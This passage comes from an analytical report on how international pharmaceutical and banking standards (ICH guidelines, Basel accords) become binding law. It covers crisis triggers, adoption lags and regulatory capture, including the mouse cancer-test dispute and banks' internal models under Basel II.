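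### Brief attention and lasting powers

Birkland writes that a severe disaster can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but doesn't guarantee any change in policy. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested this by comparing the floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with how each country's policies on disaster risk changed over the following four years. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve their policies more than others, and the relationship was very weak and slightly negative.

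That study is only loosely relevant to safety standards for companies. Governments scored their own progress, and a flood has no manufacturer for voters to blame. Blame seems to matter, since *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists villains and victims among the factors that separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones. It also lists a run of similar crises, and a government that had already worked on a reform that others blocked. The American drug bill of 1938 fits that last description, and Japan's reform may too.

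Studies of famous disasters can easily exaggerate their influence. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) wanted to know how regulatory change happens after a crisis, so they chose crises that typically led to it. Their sample can't show how often a crisis leads to no regulatory change, though they suggest mass shootings in the United States as a possible example. They also cite a 1990 US acid rain programme as regulation that came without a crisis. Birkland accepts a related limit on his own theory, that nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

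Public attention also fades. Birkland draws on Anthony Downs's older idea that the public discovers a problem with alarm and later realises what a solution would cost. Supporters of a new law therefore hurry, while opponents try to delay it until the alarm has passed. The Basel Committee did not agree on the package meant to complete the response to the financial crisis until 2017, nine years after the crisis. By then the public was much calmer, and banks could argue about costs.

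A new disaster can also draw attention away from the risks an earlier one exposed. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States concentrated on homeland security and paid less attention to natural hazards. This weakened its ability to manage disasters, as became clear during Hurricane Katrina, according to a summary of Birkland's research on the Scholars Strategy Network page *Thomas A. Birkland*.

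Legal powers can last much longer than public attention. The approval powers behind E6 dated from the thalidomide disaster more than thirty years earlier, and the American agencies still use the banking law that followed the debt crisis of 1982. A disaster may therefore influence a safety standard indirectly and long afterwards, and a search for disasters just before each law would miss that influence.

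An international standard can also limit what a country does after a disaster. In 2010 the French drug agency revealed that the diabetes drug Mediator had killed roughly 500 to 2,000 patients over thirty years, and the government promised stricter criteria for approving medicines. Dagron questions whether that decision was still France's to make, because the ICH guidelines had made it extremely difficult for a national regulator to change its criteria alone.

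### Rivals and threats

Foreign competition led the American agencies to replace their own plan in 1986 with one developed jointly with Britain. Oatley goes further, saying that Congress made higher capital requirements depend on an international agreement, but the 1983 Act required the agencies to set minimum levels with or without one.

Fear of being undercut can also prevent hardening. It was the banks' main argument against the American plan in 1986, and one reason Britain and the EU postponed parts of the newest Basel rules in 2025. The fear makes a common rule more likely only if someone can make rivals follow it. In 1987 American and British regulators plausibly could, because foreign banks wanted to do business in New York and London. Today no authority outside the United States has comparable influence over American banks.

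This fear seems to have played little part in the adoption of E6, probably because drug regulators examine every new medicine that a company wants to sell in their market, including those from abroad. A foreign company with poor trial data therefore gains little advantage over a careful domestic one. A thinly capitalised foreign bank, by contrast, could offer American customers cheaper loans than its domestic rivals.

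The threat of legislation, known as the "shadow of hierarchy," is a better explanation of why voluntary standards appear than of why they become law. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008), a study of European environmental policy, found that this threat made industries willing to regulate themselves. If their promises satisfy the government, no law follows. The threat produces hardening only when companies expect a law anyway and prefer one based on the standards they wrote themselves.

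Neither the pharmaceutical nor the banking history contains a clear case of an industry adopting a voluntary code to avoid legislation. Drug companies were already subject to binding approval laws when the ICH wrote E6, so a voluntary code couldn't have kept them free of regulation. In banking, the closest parallel is the implicit threat to shut poorly capitalised foreign banks out of New York and London. But that was a threat to restrict market access rather than to legislate, and it put pressure on foreign supervisors as much as on banks.

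A threat can even destroy the voluntary standard it was meant to support. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes an attempt to agree on a common shipping container for transport within Europe. Companies that combined road and rail transport began the work in the mid-1990s and reached a preliminary agreement on the main dimensions by May 1997. The container would have carried up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the standard international one.

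In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the container design as an official standard. Its use would have remained voluntary, but the Commission also hinted at further laws to promote it and refused to say what they would contain. Rumours spread that other containers would have to leave the market after a few years. The industry took the threat seriously, and the cooperation began to fail almost at once. In the end European legislators relaxed the existing rules.

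In Meyer's account, the threat exposed a private process to political conflict. A canal operator who would have preferred a narrower container could ignore a voluntary design, but had good reason to fight one that might become compulsory. Companies that expect a voluntary standard to become binding may therefore bargain over it as hard as they would over a law, or refuse to agree at all.

### One rule, and the power to impose it

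The wish for one rule in place of many explains why the ICH exists. Dagron notes that separate national procedures were expensive for governments and companies, delayed new drugs and kept some drugs out of some countries. But companies usually get the savings as soon as regulators accept work done to the common standard, even if the standard isn't compulsory. The FDA, for example, accepted applications in the common format for more than a decade before requiring it.

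Demand for a single rule therefore tends to produce a shared text and reduce resistance to it. The uneven progress of the filing format suggests that whether the text becomes law depends more on what the authorities can do than on this demand.

Japan's treatment of clinical trials is an even closer comparison, because both kinds of trial took place in the same country. The 1997 ordinance applied to trials that companies ran to get a new drug approved. Trials that doctors ran for other purposes had only ethical guidelines from 2003, without legal force, according to *A survey of attitudes toward clinical research among physicians* at Kyoto University Hospital. In 2012 it emerged that doctors' large trials of the drug Diovan, run after it went on sale, contained false data. A Clinical Trials Act took effect in April 2018, according to *Medical Affairs in Pharmaceutical Companies and Related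 Pharmaceutical Regulations in Japan*. Trials outside the approval system came under a binding law about twenty years later than the others, and only after a scandal of their own.

In banking, legal power is a much poorer guide to timing. The EU adopted Basel II before the United States did, and both finished Basel III in 2013, even though the EU had to pass new laws for each accord and the American agencies could write their own rules. Quaglia makes a similar objection to theories based on how many people can veto a rule. Both the United States and the EU have many, and the number hardly changed between the two accords, yet each complied with one accord and not the other.

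The difference from medicines is probably that a bank regulator can do nothing, leaving the old capital ratio in place while banks carry on lending. A drug regulator has to decide on each application, and needs some standard of evidence to do so. Legal power makes it easier for regulators to act, but it also makes it easier for bank regulators to wait.

### Which combinations were enough

No single factor explains all of these laws, but a few combinations look sufficient. A crisis, a ready proposal and officials who wanted to use it were enough in the United States in 1983 and probably in Japan in 1996. For the first Basel accord, the decisive combination was fear of foreign rivals, legal power at home and influence over those rivals' access to major markets. A convenient legal power and demand for a single format were enough to make the ICH's filing format compulsory in Europe and Japan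 without a crisis.

Two European laws fit none of these combinations. Making Good Clinical Practice and Basel II binding in the EU required new legislation, which passed in 2001 and 2006 respectively, without a recent disaster. The Good Clinical Practice law took several years to pass, while the Basel II law took only two, perhaps because few banks in Europe expected to lose from it. An agreed text and weak opposition can evidently be enough to make a standard binding.

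All of this evidence is weak. Five factors that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, but the two histories contain only about fifteen attempts at hardening. Those attempts also influenced one another, so the American, British and European delays over the newest Basel rules aren't three independent observations.

Medicines and banking are also familiar examples because so many of their standards became law, so we can't tell from them how often the same combinations fail elsewhere. The American delays over Basel II and the 2017 package are the most useful evidence in the two histories, because regulators had the legal power and an agreed text and still did not act promptly. Anyone who judges today whether a threat was credible or a proposal ready already knows whether a law followed, which makes a trigger much easier to identify now than it would have been beforehand.

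## How long hardening takes

The ICH approved E6 in May 1996, and Japan made its content binding ten months later. The European Union took almost five years to pass its law on clinical trials, and sponsors there did not have to comply for another three. E6 therefore took ten months, about five years or about eight years to harden, depending on the jurisdiction and on whether hardening is dated from when the law passed or from when sponsors had to comply.

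### Five lags

At least five lags separate a danger from a rule that authorities enforce in many countries:

- Harm to standard is the time from the event that exposes a danger to agreement on a text.
- Standard to law is the time from that agreement to a binding rule based on it.
- Law to application is the time from the passing of the rule to the day companies must comply.
- Application to enforcement is the time from that day until an authority first acts against a breach.
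- First to last adopter is the time the rule takes to spread between countries.

The table covers the EU in all four cases because the EU has written at least part of E6 and of each Basel standard into law. It also includes the United States for comparison. Times are rounded to the nearest half-year.

| | E6 (May 1996) | Basel I (July 1988) | Basel II (June 2004) | Basel package (December 2017) |
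|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to standard | No clear starting event | 6 years from the 1982 debt crisis | No clear starting event | 9 years from the 2008 crisis |
| Standard to EU law | 5 years | 1½ years | 2 years | 6½ years |
| EU law to application | 3 years | 3 years | ½ year | ½ year |
| Standard to application in the EU | 8 years | 4½ years | 2½ years | 7 years |
| Standard to US law | Never, but guidance after 1 year | ½ year | 3½ years | No final rule after almost 9 years |
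| Gap between EU and US law | None to measure | 1 year | 1½ years | 2½ years so far |

The first Basel accord took the least time of the four to pass into EU law, and the 2017 package took the most. Measured to the date companies had to comply, Basel II was the fastest and E6 the slowest. A table for Japan instead of the EU would put E6 among the fast cases. The column for the 2017 package leaves out the trading-book rules, which the Committee finished in January 2019 and the EU now plans to apply from January 2027, eight years later.

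The starting point is also open to choice. The first Basel accord came six years after the Latin American debt crisis, but fourteen years after Herstatt failed. The Committee took five years to get from its first formal proposal for Basel II to the final text. Jeric's *Managing risks, preventing crises* puts the time at almost a decade, presumably because it includes the earlier debate about the first accord's weaknesses.

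A long wait between a law's passage and its application can be deliberate, like the years banks were given to raise capital before the 8% ratio applied. Other delays are practical. The EU passed its current regulation on clinical trials in 2014 but made its start date depend on the completion of a shared computer system, and the regulation did not apply until January 2022. Sponsors could still submit new trials under the old rules for another year. The new system became mandatory on 31 January 2023, according to the European Commission's *Second survey on the implementation of the Clinical Trials Regulation* (2023).

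The start of enforcement is the hardest date to establish. Bank supervisors usually press a weak bank in private before they issue a formal order. They also have nothing to enforce if every large bank already meets the minimum, as the Committee reported in September 1993. For medicines, enforcement could come before the law, because European regulators could already reject the results of a badly run trial.

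### What makes adoption slow

The need for new legislation delayed E6 by years in Europe but delayed Basel II there much less. Britain and the EU delayed the 2017 package because they were waiting for the United States. Statistical studies of many countries suggest other causes, including the influence of banks, the complexity of the standard and the damage from earlier crises.

*The Power of Delay* (2021) analyses when the Basel Committee's members adopted the various parts of Basel III between 2011 and 2019. Countries where companies borrow mainly from banks adopted the parts that favoured banks sooner, and the parts that hurt them later, than countries where companies raise more of their money by selling shares and bonds. The study attributes this to "structural power", meaning that a government must keep its economy's main source of credit healthy, so it will protect banks even if they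 never lobby.

The EU's lower capital requirement for loans to small firms fits this explanation better than the American record on the 2017 package does, though most of that record falls outside the study's period. American companies rely less on banks than European ones do, yet other members are waiting for the United States. Open opposition from banks and a change of officials explain the American delay better than structural power does.

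Complexity is a bigger obstacle for countries outside the Committee. In *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, Jones and Zeitz (2017) divided Basel II into ten components and used surveys of bank regulators to count how many of them 100 such jurisdictions had adopted. By 2015, more than ten years after the Committee agreed on the text, the average was 3.5 components, and 29 jurisdictions had adopted none. Only 19 let banks use their own models for any type of risk, and that number had not grown since 2010.

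Regulators need skilled staff and a lot of information to check a bank's models. Even the simpler method for company loans relies on credit ratings, which are little use in a country where most borrowers have none. Jones and Zeitz found that countries with larger financial sectors relative to their economies tended to adopt more of Basel II and Basel III. Their sample was small, and they present their regressions only as initial support for their explanations.

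The first Basel accord was much simpler than Basel II and spread much further, but it also had the backing of the IMF and the World Bank. Nobody ran a similar campaign for Basel II.

Crises seem to speed up the writing of standards but make countries less likely to adopt them. The American law of 1983 and the quick agreement on Basel III suggest the first effect. For the second, Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, studied 107 countries and found that those that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to implement the first accord, which contradicts the idea that governments learn from such crises. After a crisis, a country's banks may have lost much of their capital, which makes a higher minimum hardest to meet.

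Ho's most consistent finding was that democracies were more likely to implement the accord. He also found some evidence that corruption and divided government made implementation less likely. A later study, *Compliance with International Soft Law: Is the Adoption of Soft Law Predictable?*, repeated the analysis with a neural network, a statistical model that can detect more complicated patterns, and also found that democracy had a positive effect.

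Amano reaches the opposite conclusion about macroprudential rules, which restrain lending in good times to make a banking crisis less likely. Amano argues that democratic governments tend to resist these rules because voters can't easily tell afterwards whether a rule prevented a crisis, while people who wanted to borrow notice the restriction at once. Both findings could be right, because most voters would barely have noticed the first Basel accord, whereas limits on mortgage lending affect them directly. In that case, democracy's effect on the lag depends on whom a particular standard burdens.

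A standard can also be replaced before a country has finished implementing it. According to Lyngen, the Basel Committee's 2011 progress report showed that the United States had still not fully implemented Basel II. By then the Committee had already published Basel III. Slow countries had more time to implement E6, which the ICH first revised in 2016, twenty years after its release, according to *Stakeholders’ views on the most and least helpful aspects*.

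### What makes adoption fast

Access to foreign markets gave governments a reason to adopt the first accord, and statistics on Basel II show the same motive. Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, tested whether a regulator's decision depends on earlier decisions in countries it has ties to. They used spatial lag models, which measure distance between countries by business or professional links instead of miles.

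Suppose a country's banks have three foreign subsidiaries, two in a country that has adopted eight components of Basel II and one in a country that has adopted only two components. The average number of components adopted, weighted by subsidiaries, is six. If regulators follow the markets their banks have entered, countries with a high average should adopt more components than otherwise similar countries with a low one.

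Jones and Zeitz found this pattern for countries where a regulator's own banks operated and among regulators in the same international networks. The results held after they controlled for IMF influence. A regulator that matches the rules abroad makes it easier for its banks to expand there, so market access probably explains part of the effect. Regulators in a network may learn from or imitate one another.

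The effect was weaker for foreign banks entering a country, although the study's most vivid example involves such banks. In 2008 Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks. Colombia, whose foreign banks came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, had adopted six components of Basel II. Madagascar, whose foreign banks came from France, Mauritius and Mali, had adopted one. The two countries also differ in wealth and in the size of their financial systems, so the example illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it.

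Most home countries of major banks met the Basel Committee's 1992 deadline, but most members missed its deadline for the 2017 package. The two largest financial centres backed the earlier standard, and a directive made its deadline legally binding in the European Community. Whether members meet a non-binding deadline depends on whether they still want the result when the date arrives.

The ICH gives new regulatory members five years to implement a group of five guidelines called Tier 2, and those that do so can qualify for election to its management committee. It commissioned a survey in 2024 partly to determine which newer members qualified, according to Eglovitch (2024), in *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*. Among these members, implementation of the Tier 2 guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. Some of the rise may reflect a change in membership,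 since Britain and Egypt joined during this period.

Even so, implementation can take a very long time. The 2024 survey identified M4, the common filing format and one of the five guidelines, as a particular difficulty for some newer members, more than twenty years after the EU and Japan had made it compulsory. RAPS reported that the obstacles found in a 2021 ICH survey of regulators included too few staff, conflicts with local requirements and poor understanding of the guidelines.

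Regulators in rich countries can fall behind too. Guideline Q12 covers changes to how a company makes a medicine after it has been approved. The FDA implemented the guideline in May 2021 and Japan in October 2021, while China began a pilot in August 2023. All other ICH members were still working on it or had not implemented it by June 2024, according to *A Global Industry Survey on Post-Approval Change Management and Use of Reliance*.

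Britain, by contrast, has removed most of the lag for future versions of E6 because its regulations already cover any changes the ICH makes to the guideline's principles.

### Adoption on paper and in practice

Many counts of adoption include any country that has put some part of a standard into its rules. By this measure, 71 of the 100 jurisdictions that Jones and Zeitz studied had adopted Basel II by 2015, but 18 of those 71 had adopted only one or two of its ten components.

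The average of 3.5 somewhat understates how much of Basel II countries adopted. The ten components include alternatives, such as three ways to calculate the risk of loans, and no country needs all of them. A country could cover every subject in Basel II with five: a simple method for each of the three types of risk, the rules on supervision and the rules on what banks must publish. Without the 29 jurisdictions that adopted nothing, the average rises to about five.

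But many countries left out whole parts of the standard. Only 39 of the 71 adopters took something from all three (capital, supervision and public disclosure). Twelve adopted only rules on capital, without the rules on supervision that help make a capital ratio reliable. That may be sensible for a country with small, simple banks, but it means that two countries on the same list of adopters can have very different rules.

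The data come from voluntary surveys in which regulators described their own rules. Jones and Zeitz warn that regulators who had adopted the standards were probably more likely to reply, so the true level of adoption may be lower. The surveys also can't show whether supervisors enforce the rules they have adopted. Some supervisors adopt rules that match an international standard but let banks avoid their purpose. Scholars call this "cosmetic" or "mock" compliance and have documented it even among the Committee's own members. Walter (2004) writes in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* that most developing countries "formally adopted" the first accord in the 1990s, but its apparent success is uncertain because formal adoption may not have changed how much capital their banks really had.

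The ICH tries to measure the difference by asking about implementation and adherence separately. Adherence means that a regulator adequately applies a guideline in its daily work. RAPS reported that in the 2019 survey, every regulator said it adhered to the guidelines it had implemented. Companies mostly agreed or thought it was too early to tell.

The 2024 survey, which covered 19 regulators and 26 companies, found a wider gap between implementation and adherence among the ICH's longest-standing members. Five authorities, including those of the EU, Japan and the United States, had each implemented between 86% and 100% of a selection of guidelines that newer members may adopt last. Adherence, meaning the share of those guidelines they applied in practice, ranged from 28% to 86%, according to the ICH's summary.

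The gap may be partly temporary. The four guidelines with the weakest results were about two years old, and no one can judge how a regulator handles the relevant questions until it receives applications that raise them. The European Medicines Agency cites the same survey as evidence that the EU adequately implements and adheres to the guidelines. That may well be true, since the published summary gives a range for the five authorities, not individual scores.

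## Who shapes the rules: regulatory capture

A country can adopt an international standard on time, enforce it faithfully and still end up with a rule that serves companies better than the public. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics have alleged capture at both the ICH, where drug companies sit beside the regulators, and the Basel Committee, where banks have no seat.

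### From Stigler's theory to a stricter test

The economist George Stigler put forward the best-known theory of capture in 1971. He argued that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Occupational licensing, one of his examples, can protect licence holders from new competitors. He advised scholars to look for a rule's real purpose in who gains and who loses, because its announced goals may be unrelated to its effects.

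But almost every rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote another economist, Roger Noll, who warned that a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". They want three things from anyone who alleges capture:

- a defensible account of the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
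- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal commission regulating railroads. He wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that the older it got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have repeatedly quoted his letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter contains only a prediction, by someone who may have had an interest in the matter, and does not show what the commission later did.

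New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding". They say the former regulator of American airlines comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive. A test this strict will miss some real capture, which they accept because they think false accusations are much more common.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish two degrees of capture. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but the public is still better off than with no rule. It is strong when the public would gain if the government abolished the rule or started again. In the book's conclusion, they suggest that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

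### Lobbying, expertise and honest agreement

Lobbying can fail to change a rule, or even improve it. BioCentury's *Pharmas want ICH to streamline toxicity requirements for severe diseases* (2019) reported that drug companies wanted a guideline that would drop, shorten or postpone some animal tests of drugs for severe diseases, which might get treatments to patients up to three years sooner. The ICH's agreement would be capture only if patients lost more from the reduced or delayed testing than they gained from earlier treatment.

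Relying on an industry's expertise can lead to capture when regulators can't check what companies tell them, but it isn't capture in itself. Regulators are short of staff and money, and companies often know more about the newest methods. *The Political Economy of Basle II*, a paper from the G24 group of developing countries, describes how bankers, who have better information, can persuade regulators to adopt their position, and calls this "a capture of minds".

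Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a regulator who sincerely agrees with an industry may still be captured if firms deliberately promoted a view that benefits them at the public's expense. Accepting a sound argument is not capture, even if the industry profits. Most disputes about capture are about whether the industry's argument was sound, so the test begins with an account of the public interest.

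### Where industry can bend a standard

Industry has at least four opportunities to bend a standard:

- When experts draft the text, companies with early access can shape it before anyone else knows what is at stake.
- When a country transposes the text, firms that lost the international argument can try again at home. European banks did this over Basel III, when they won lower capital requirements for loans to small firms. But elected politicians made that choice openly, and Carpenter and Moss think capture is less likely in such decisions than in those a regulator makes alone.
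- When a regulator applies the rule, it can act leniently or let companies decide what counts as good evidence.
- When compliance is expensive, a strict rule can drive out smaller rivals. The economist Kip Viscusi noted that large American firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had complied with it, and inferred that its cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the rule survived.

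Stigler worried mainly about rules that block competitors. More recent critics usually complain that industry has weakened the rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". Critics have accused the ICH of both kinds of capture.

### Fewer cancer tests

Some drugs cause cancer too slowly for a clinical trial to reveal it. Companies therefore give a new drug to rodents for most of their lives, typically 18 to 24 months, and look for tumours. By the late 1970s, regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan had the same standards for these tests, which covered both rats and mice.

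In the 1990s drug companies and European regulators proposed at the ICH to drop the long mouse study. They argued that tumours in mice were not relevant to human risk or to decisions about new drugs. The FDA disagreed and wanted results from two species, because a drug that causes cancer in both poses the greatest threat to people. Under a compromise the ICH reached in 1997, companies still had to run the long rat study but could replace the mouse study with a six-month test on mice genetically engineered to develop tumours quickly.

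In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, Abraham and Reed argue that regulators and companies at the ICH used talk of innovation to justify the "lowering and loosening" of safety tests. They think it highly implausible that weaker tests would bring patients better treatments. The three regions already had the same standards for cancer tests, so the wish to harmonise can't explain why the ICH changed them. In *Trading risks for markets* (2001), they cite the proceedings of the ICH's own conferences.

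*Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) draws on interviews with 53 people, including regulators, company scientists and outside experts, to trace how the new mouse test came into use. When the ICH accepted the test, nobody had checked whether it could reliably identify drugs that cause cancer. Thirty companies, mainly drug makers, then provided the core funding for a $35 million programme to find out, and people from industry filled all nine seats on its steering committee.

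The programme tested 21 substances on the new mice, of which six were known to cause cancer in people and 15 were not. This selection was better suited to finding false alarms, which can make a company lose a product, than missed carcinogens, which can harm patients. A former senior FDA scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that regulators would have chosen different substances, but that the agency "went along with it".

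Researchers ran 32 tests on the six human carcinogens. Seventeen detected the danger, nine missed it and six gave unclear results. That 53% success rate is poor, but companies were not supposed to rely on these mice alone. A US government institute found that the new test did better when combined with a long rat study.

The results in practice were also worrying. By the mid-2000s the FDA had received results for 17 drugs from the most popular version of the test, and 16 were negative. Most of those 16 drugs had tested positive both in rats and in laboratory tests for genetic damage. American and European regulators responded by recommending 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15.

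Officials and companies describe this as learning, but Abraham and Ballinger see a captured regulator trying to rescue its reputation. They argue that the test's weaknesses were already visible during the validation programme, so a regulator that was only learning would have acted earlier. But by 2003 the FDA had reviewed only 24 completed tests of all types and the European agency eight, so a cautious regulator waiting for more evidence might have behaved in much the same way.

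### What later studies say about the dropped tests

Some later evidence supports the claim that regulators could do without certain animal tests. The NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, pooled data from AstraZeneca and 17 other companies on a test that gave animals a single large dose and used death as its endpoint. The NC3Rs reports that the data showed the test had little scientific value, and that regulators changed their requirements in response.

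The ICH also organised a study of the long rat test, which it had kept in 1997. Companies predicted what the test would find for a new drug and explained whether they thought it was worth running. Regulators assessed these arguments without knowing the company or the drug, and later compared the predictions with the results. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) reports the outcome for 45 drugs.

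In 31 of these cases the company argued that the rat test would add nothing, and at least one regulator agreed in 24 of them. The company and all the participating regulators agreed in only 12 cases, or about 27% of the total. For one heart drug, both sides predicted no tumours, but rats developed uterine cancer at about twice the exposure expected in patients. The ICH changed its guideline in 2022 so that companies can sometimes justify skipping the rat test.

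This study was much better designed than the earlier programme on mice. The regulators made their own judgments without knowing whose drug they were assessing, and often rejected what companies told them. Companies benefited from fewer long studies, but Van der Laan and Manuppello (2024), in *Reducing animal use in carcinogenicity testing*, argue that the reduction also spares many animals prolonged distress and helps patients by shortening drug development. Van der Laan is a retired regulator who also worked on the rat study, so his view of it is not independent.

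None of this proves that the ICH was right about mice in 1997. On the three-part test, Abraham and his co-authors have a defensible but incomplete account of the public interest. In their account, regulators should find dangerous drugs before patients take them, but patients also benefit from getting good drugs sooner. The ICH clearly loosened the requirement. Abraham and Ballinger warn that this could harm patients, but they do not show that more carcinogenic drugs reached them.

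Industry's responsibility is also easier to prove for the validation programme than for the 1997 decision. Companies controlled the programme and chose substances that suited their own concerns, which makes it a good candidate for weak capture. It is hard to tell who persuaded whom in the 1997 decision, because European regulators had supported dropping the mouse study from the start. The result was also a compromise, since the FDA blocked the full proposal.

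### Standards that small producers could not afford

The opposite accusation concerns Q7, the ICH's manufacturing guideline. It includes requirements for staff, equipment, storeroom temperatures and the documentation of each production step. Berman (2012), in *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation*, examines who paid for it. The ICH issued the guideline in 2000, and the World Health Organization (WHO) aligned its own manufacturing standard with it, which extended the requirements far beyond the ICH's members.

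Berman collects examples from several countries. Tim Reed, Abraham's co-author, found through fieldwork in Romania that small producers closed because they could not afford new buildings, equipment and training. India shut down state-owned vaccine makers under pressure from the WHO, although many of their failings were in documentation. China told its manufacturers to get certified by late 2004 or close, which encouraged mergers. In Nepal, international agencies bought most of the medicines for the national health programme and accepted only certified products, so small local firms lost much of their market.

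Berman finds a similar pattern with Good Clinical Practice. A large drug company can absorb the cost of monitors and records more easily than a university or public body can. Berman therefore considers the effects on noncommercial trials and on drugs for neglected diseases, which offer little profit. Berman concludes that in some settings the two standards put multinational companies' interests ahead of patients' access to treatment. But the standards also generally improved the scientific and regulatory abilities of the companies and countries that adopted them.

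Berman links the unequal costs to the ICH's membership at the time. Regulators and research-based companies from rich countries held the votes, and most of those who lost out could not vote. The WHO attended as an observer, but Berman found no evidence that the ICH had taken developing countries' interests into account.

That is a fair complaint about representation, but it doesn't establish capture. Poorly made vaccines can harm people, so a stricter manufacturing standard may serve the public even if some producers close. Berman also doesn't show that drug companies designed the guideline to get rid of small rivals. The ICH set out to harmonise rules for new drugs, while the manufacturers that closed in poorer countries mostly made generic medicines or vaccines. Governments and the WHO extended the requirements to those manufacturers. Stigler might have inferred the purpose from who benefited,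 but the stricter test requires evidence of intent.

### How large banks got to use their own models

Lall (2012) argues in *From failure to failure* that Basel II let large international banks use their own estimates of risk because those banks had captured the Basel Committee.

The Committee's first draft, in 1999, gave only a few paragraphs to the idea of using banks' internal ratings. Economists at the Bank of England had found "significant hurdles" to doing so, because outsiders couldn't easily see how the ratings worked. A study by two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed.

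The Institute of International Finance, a lobby for large banks, had been pressing for the method since November 1997. Before negotiations began, it set up a committee to advise on the new accord, and its managing director was a close friend of the Basel Committee's chairman. By mid-2000, according to Lall, every member of the Basel Committee had accepted the method, and the second draft of the accord, in 2001, described it in detail. Many small banks first learned of the method from that draft. An officer of an American community bank association told Lall that by then it was "already set in stone".

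Lall finds the same movement towards the banks' position on other parts of the accord.

| Subject | The Committee's earlier position | What the bank lobbies wanted | What Basel II contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Weights linked to outside credit ratings | Use of large banks' own risk models | Own models allowed for qualifying banks |
| Credit derivatives | An extra capital charge | No extra charge | No extra charge |
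| Falls in market prices | A standard method, proposed in 1993 | Use of banks' own models | Own models allowed, as they had been since 1996 |
| Top-rated securitised assets | 20% risk weight | A lower weight | 7% for banks using their own models |

Under the 1999 draft of the Basel II accord, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital for $100 million of top-rated securitised assets, which are claims on bundles of loans. Under the final accord, a bank that used its own models needed only $560,000 for the same assets. A former member of the Basel Committee told Lall that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks". Lall notes that rated securitised assets produced the largest losses in the 2008 crisis.

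Lall attributes the banks' success to reaching regulators before other groups did. Once regulators and banks have invested in a method, it becomes hard to abandon, so latecomers can change little. He expects this advantage to matter only when national politicians have no real opportunity to reject the deal, as he believes was true of Basel II.

Daniel Tarullo's 2008 book on Basel II also criticises the accord but explains it differently. Lall groups the book with accounts in which negotiators seek an international agreement that enough domestic groups will accept. Lall objects that Basel II favoured large banks over everyone else. However, his claim that domestic opposition came too late to matter does not fit the United States, where opposition helped delay the accord.

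### Did access bring influence?

In *Transnational regulatory capture*, Young (2012) examines the same negotiations using archives and interviews with participants. Young agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee, but finds that this access did not always bring them influence. When they did have influence, it sometimes made the rules stricter.

*Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), an earlier and broader study, compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. No single condition was sufficient for influence, and the only sufficient combination was fragile.

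Goldbach counted how often the positions of nine groups matched the final text of Basel II. The text matched 17 of the international banks' 43 proposals (40%), 28 of the Basel Committee's 45 (62%) and 18 of the American regulators' 36 (50%). The banks lost more often than they won, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they controlled the whole accord.

A count like this has limits. It gives a minor definition the same weight as a method that could save a large bank billions. It also counts a proposal as successful if the final text matches it, whoever persuaded the Committee, and a lobby may ask for more than it expects to get. Goldbach still regards capture as a problem, but attributes it to several coalitions of banks, politicians and regulators, some national and some international.

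Lall and Young disagree partly about what to count. Lall concentrates on important provisions where the Committee moved towards the banks' position, while Young looks at how often lobbying worked. Both can be right, because banks could lose most of their arguments and still win the most valuable ones.

The case for capture is strongest on internal models. In 1999, the Committee made clear what would serve the public interest when it promised at least to maintain the overall level of capital and to make competition between banks more equal. The change to internal models went against both promises, since the Committee estimated in a 2006 study that banks using the most advanced method would need up to 26.7% less capital, while those on the standard method would need 1.7% more.

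Industry's role is harder to establish. The banks clearly acted, and the order of events suggests that they changed regulators' minds. But regulators had their own reasons to want a finer measure of risk than the 1988 accord offered. Those reasons explain why regulators were open to using models, but not why they accepted much lower capital requirements for the largest banks after promising to avoid a general fall in capital.

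The internal models probably meet the test, which requires only that industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. This looks like weak capture, since banks still had to meet a capital requirement. The evidence does not support the same conclusion about Basel II as a whole, because the banks lost so often.

### Lobbying over Basel III

Lall makes a similar accusation about Basel III. In June 2010 the Institute of International Finance predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the United States, Japan and the eurozone by 3.1% by 2015 and destroy more than nine million jobs. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, estimated the loss of output at 0.38% over five years. A month after that estimate appeared, regulators still settled on a lower minimum than many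 critics wanted.

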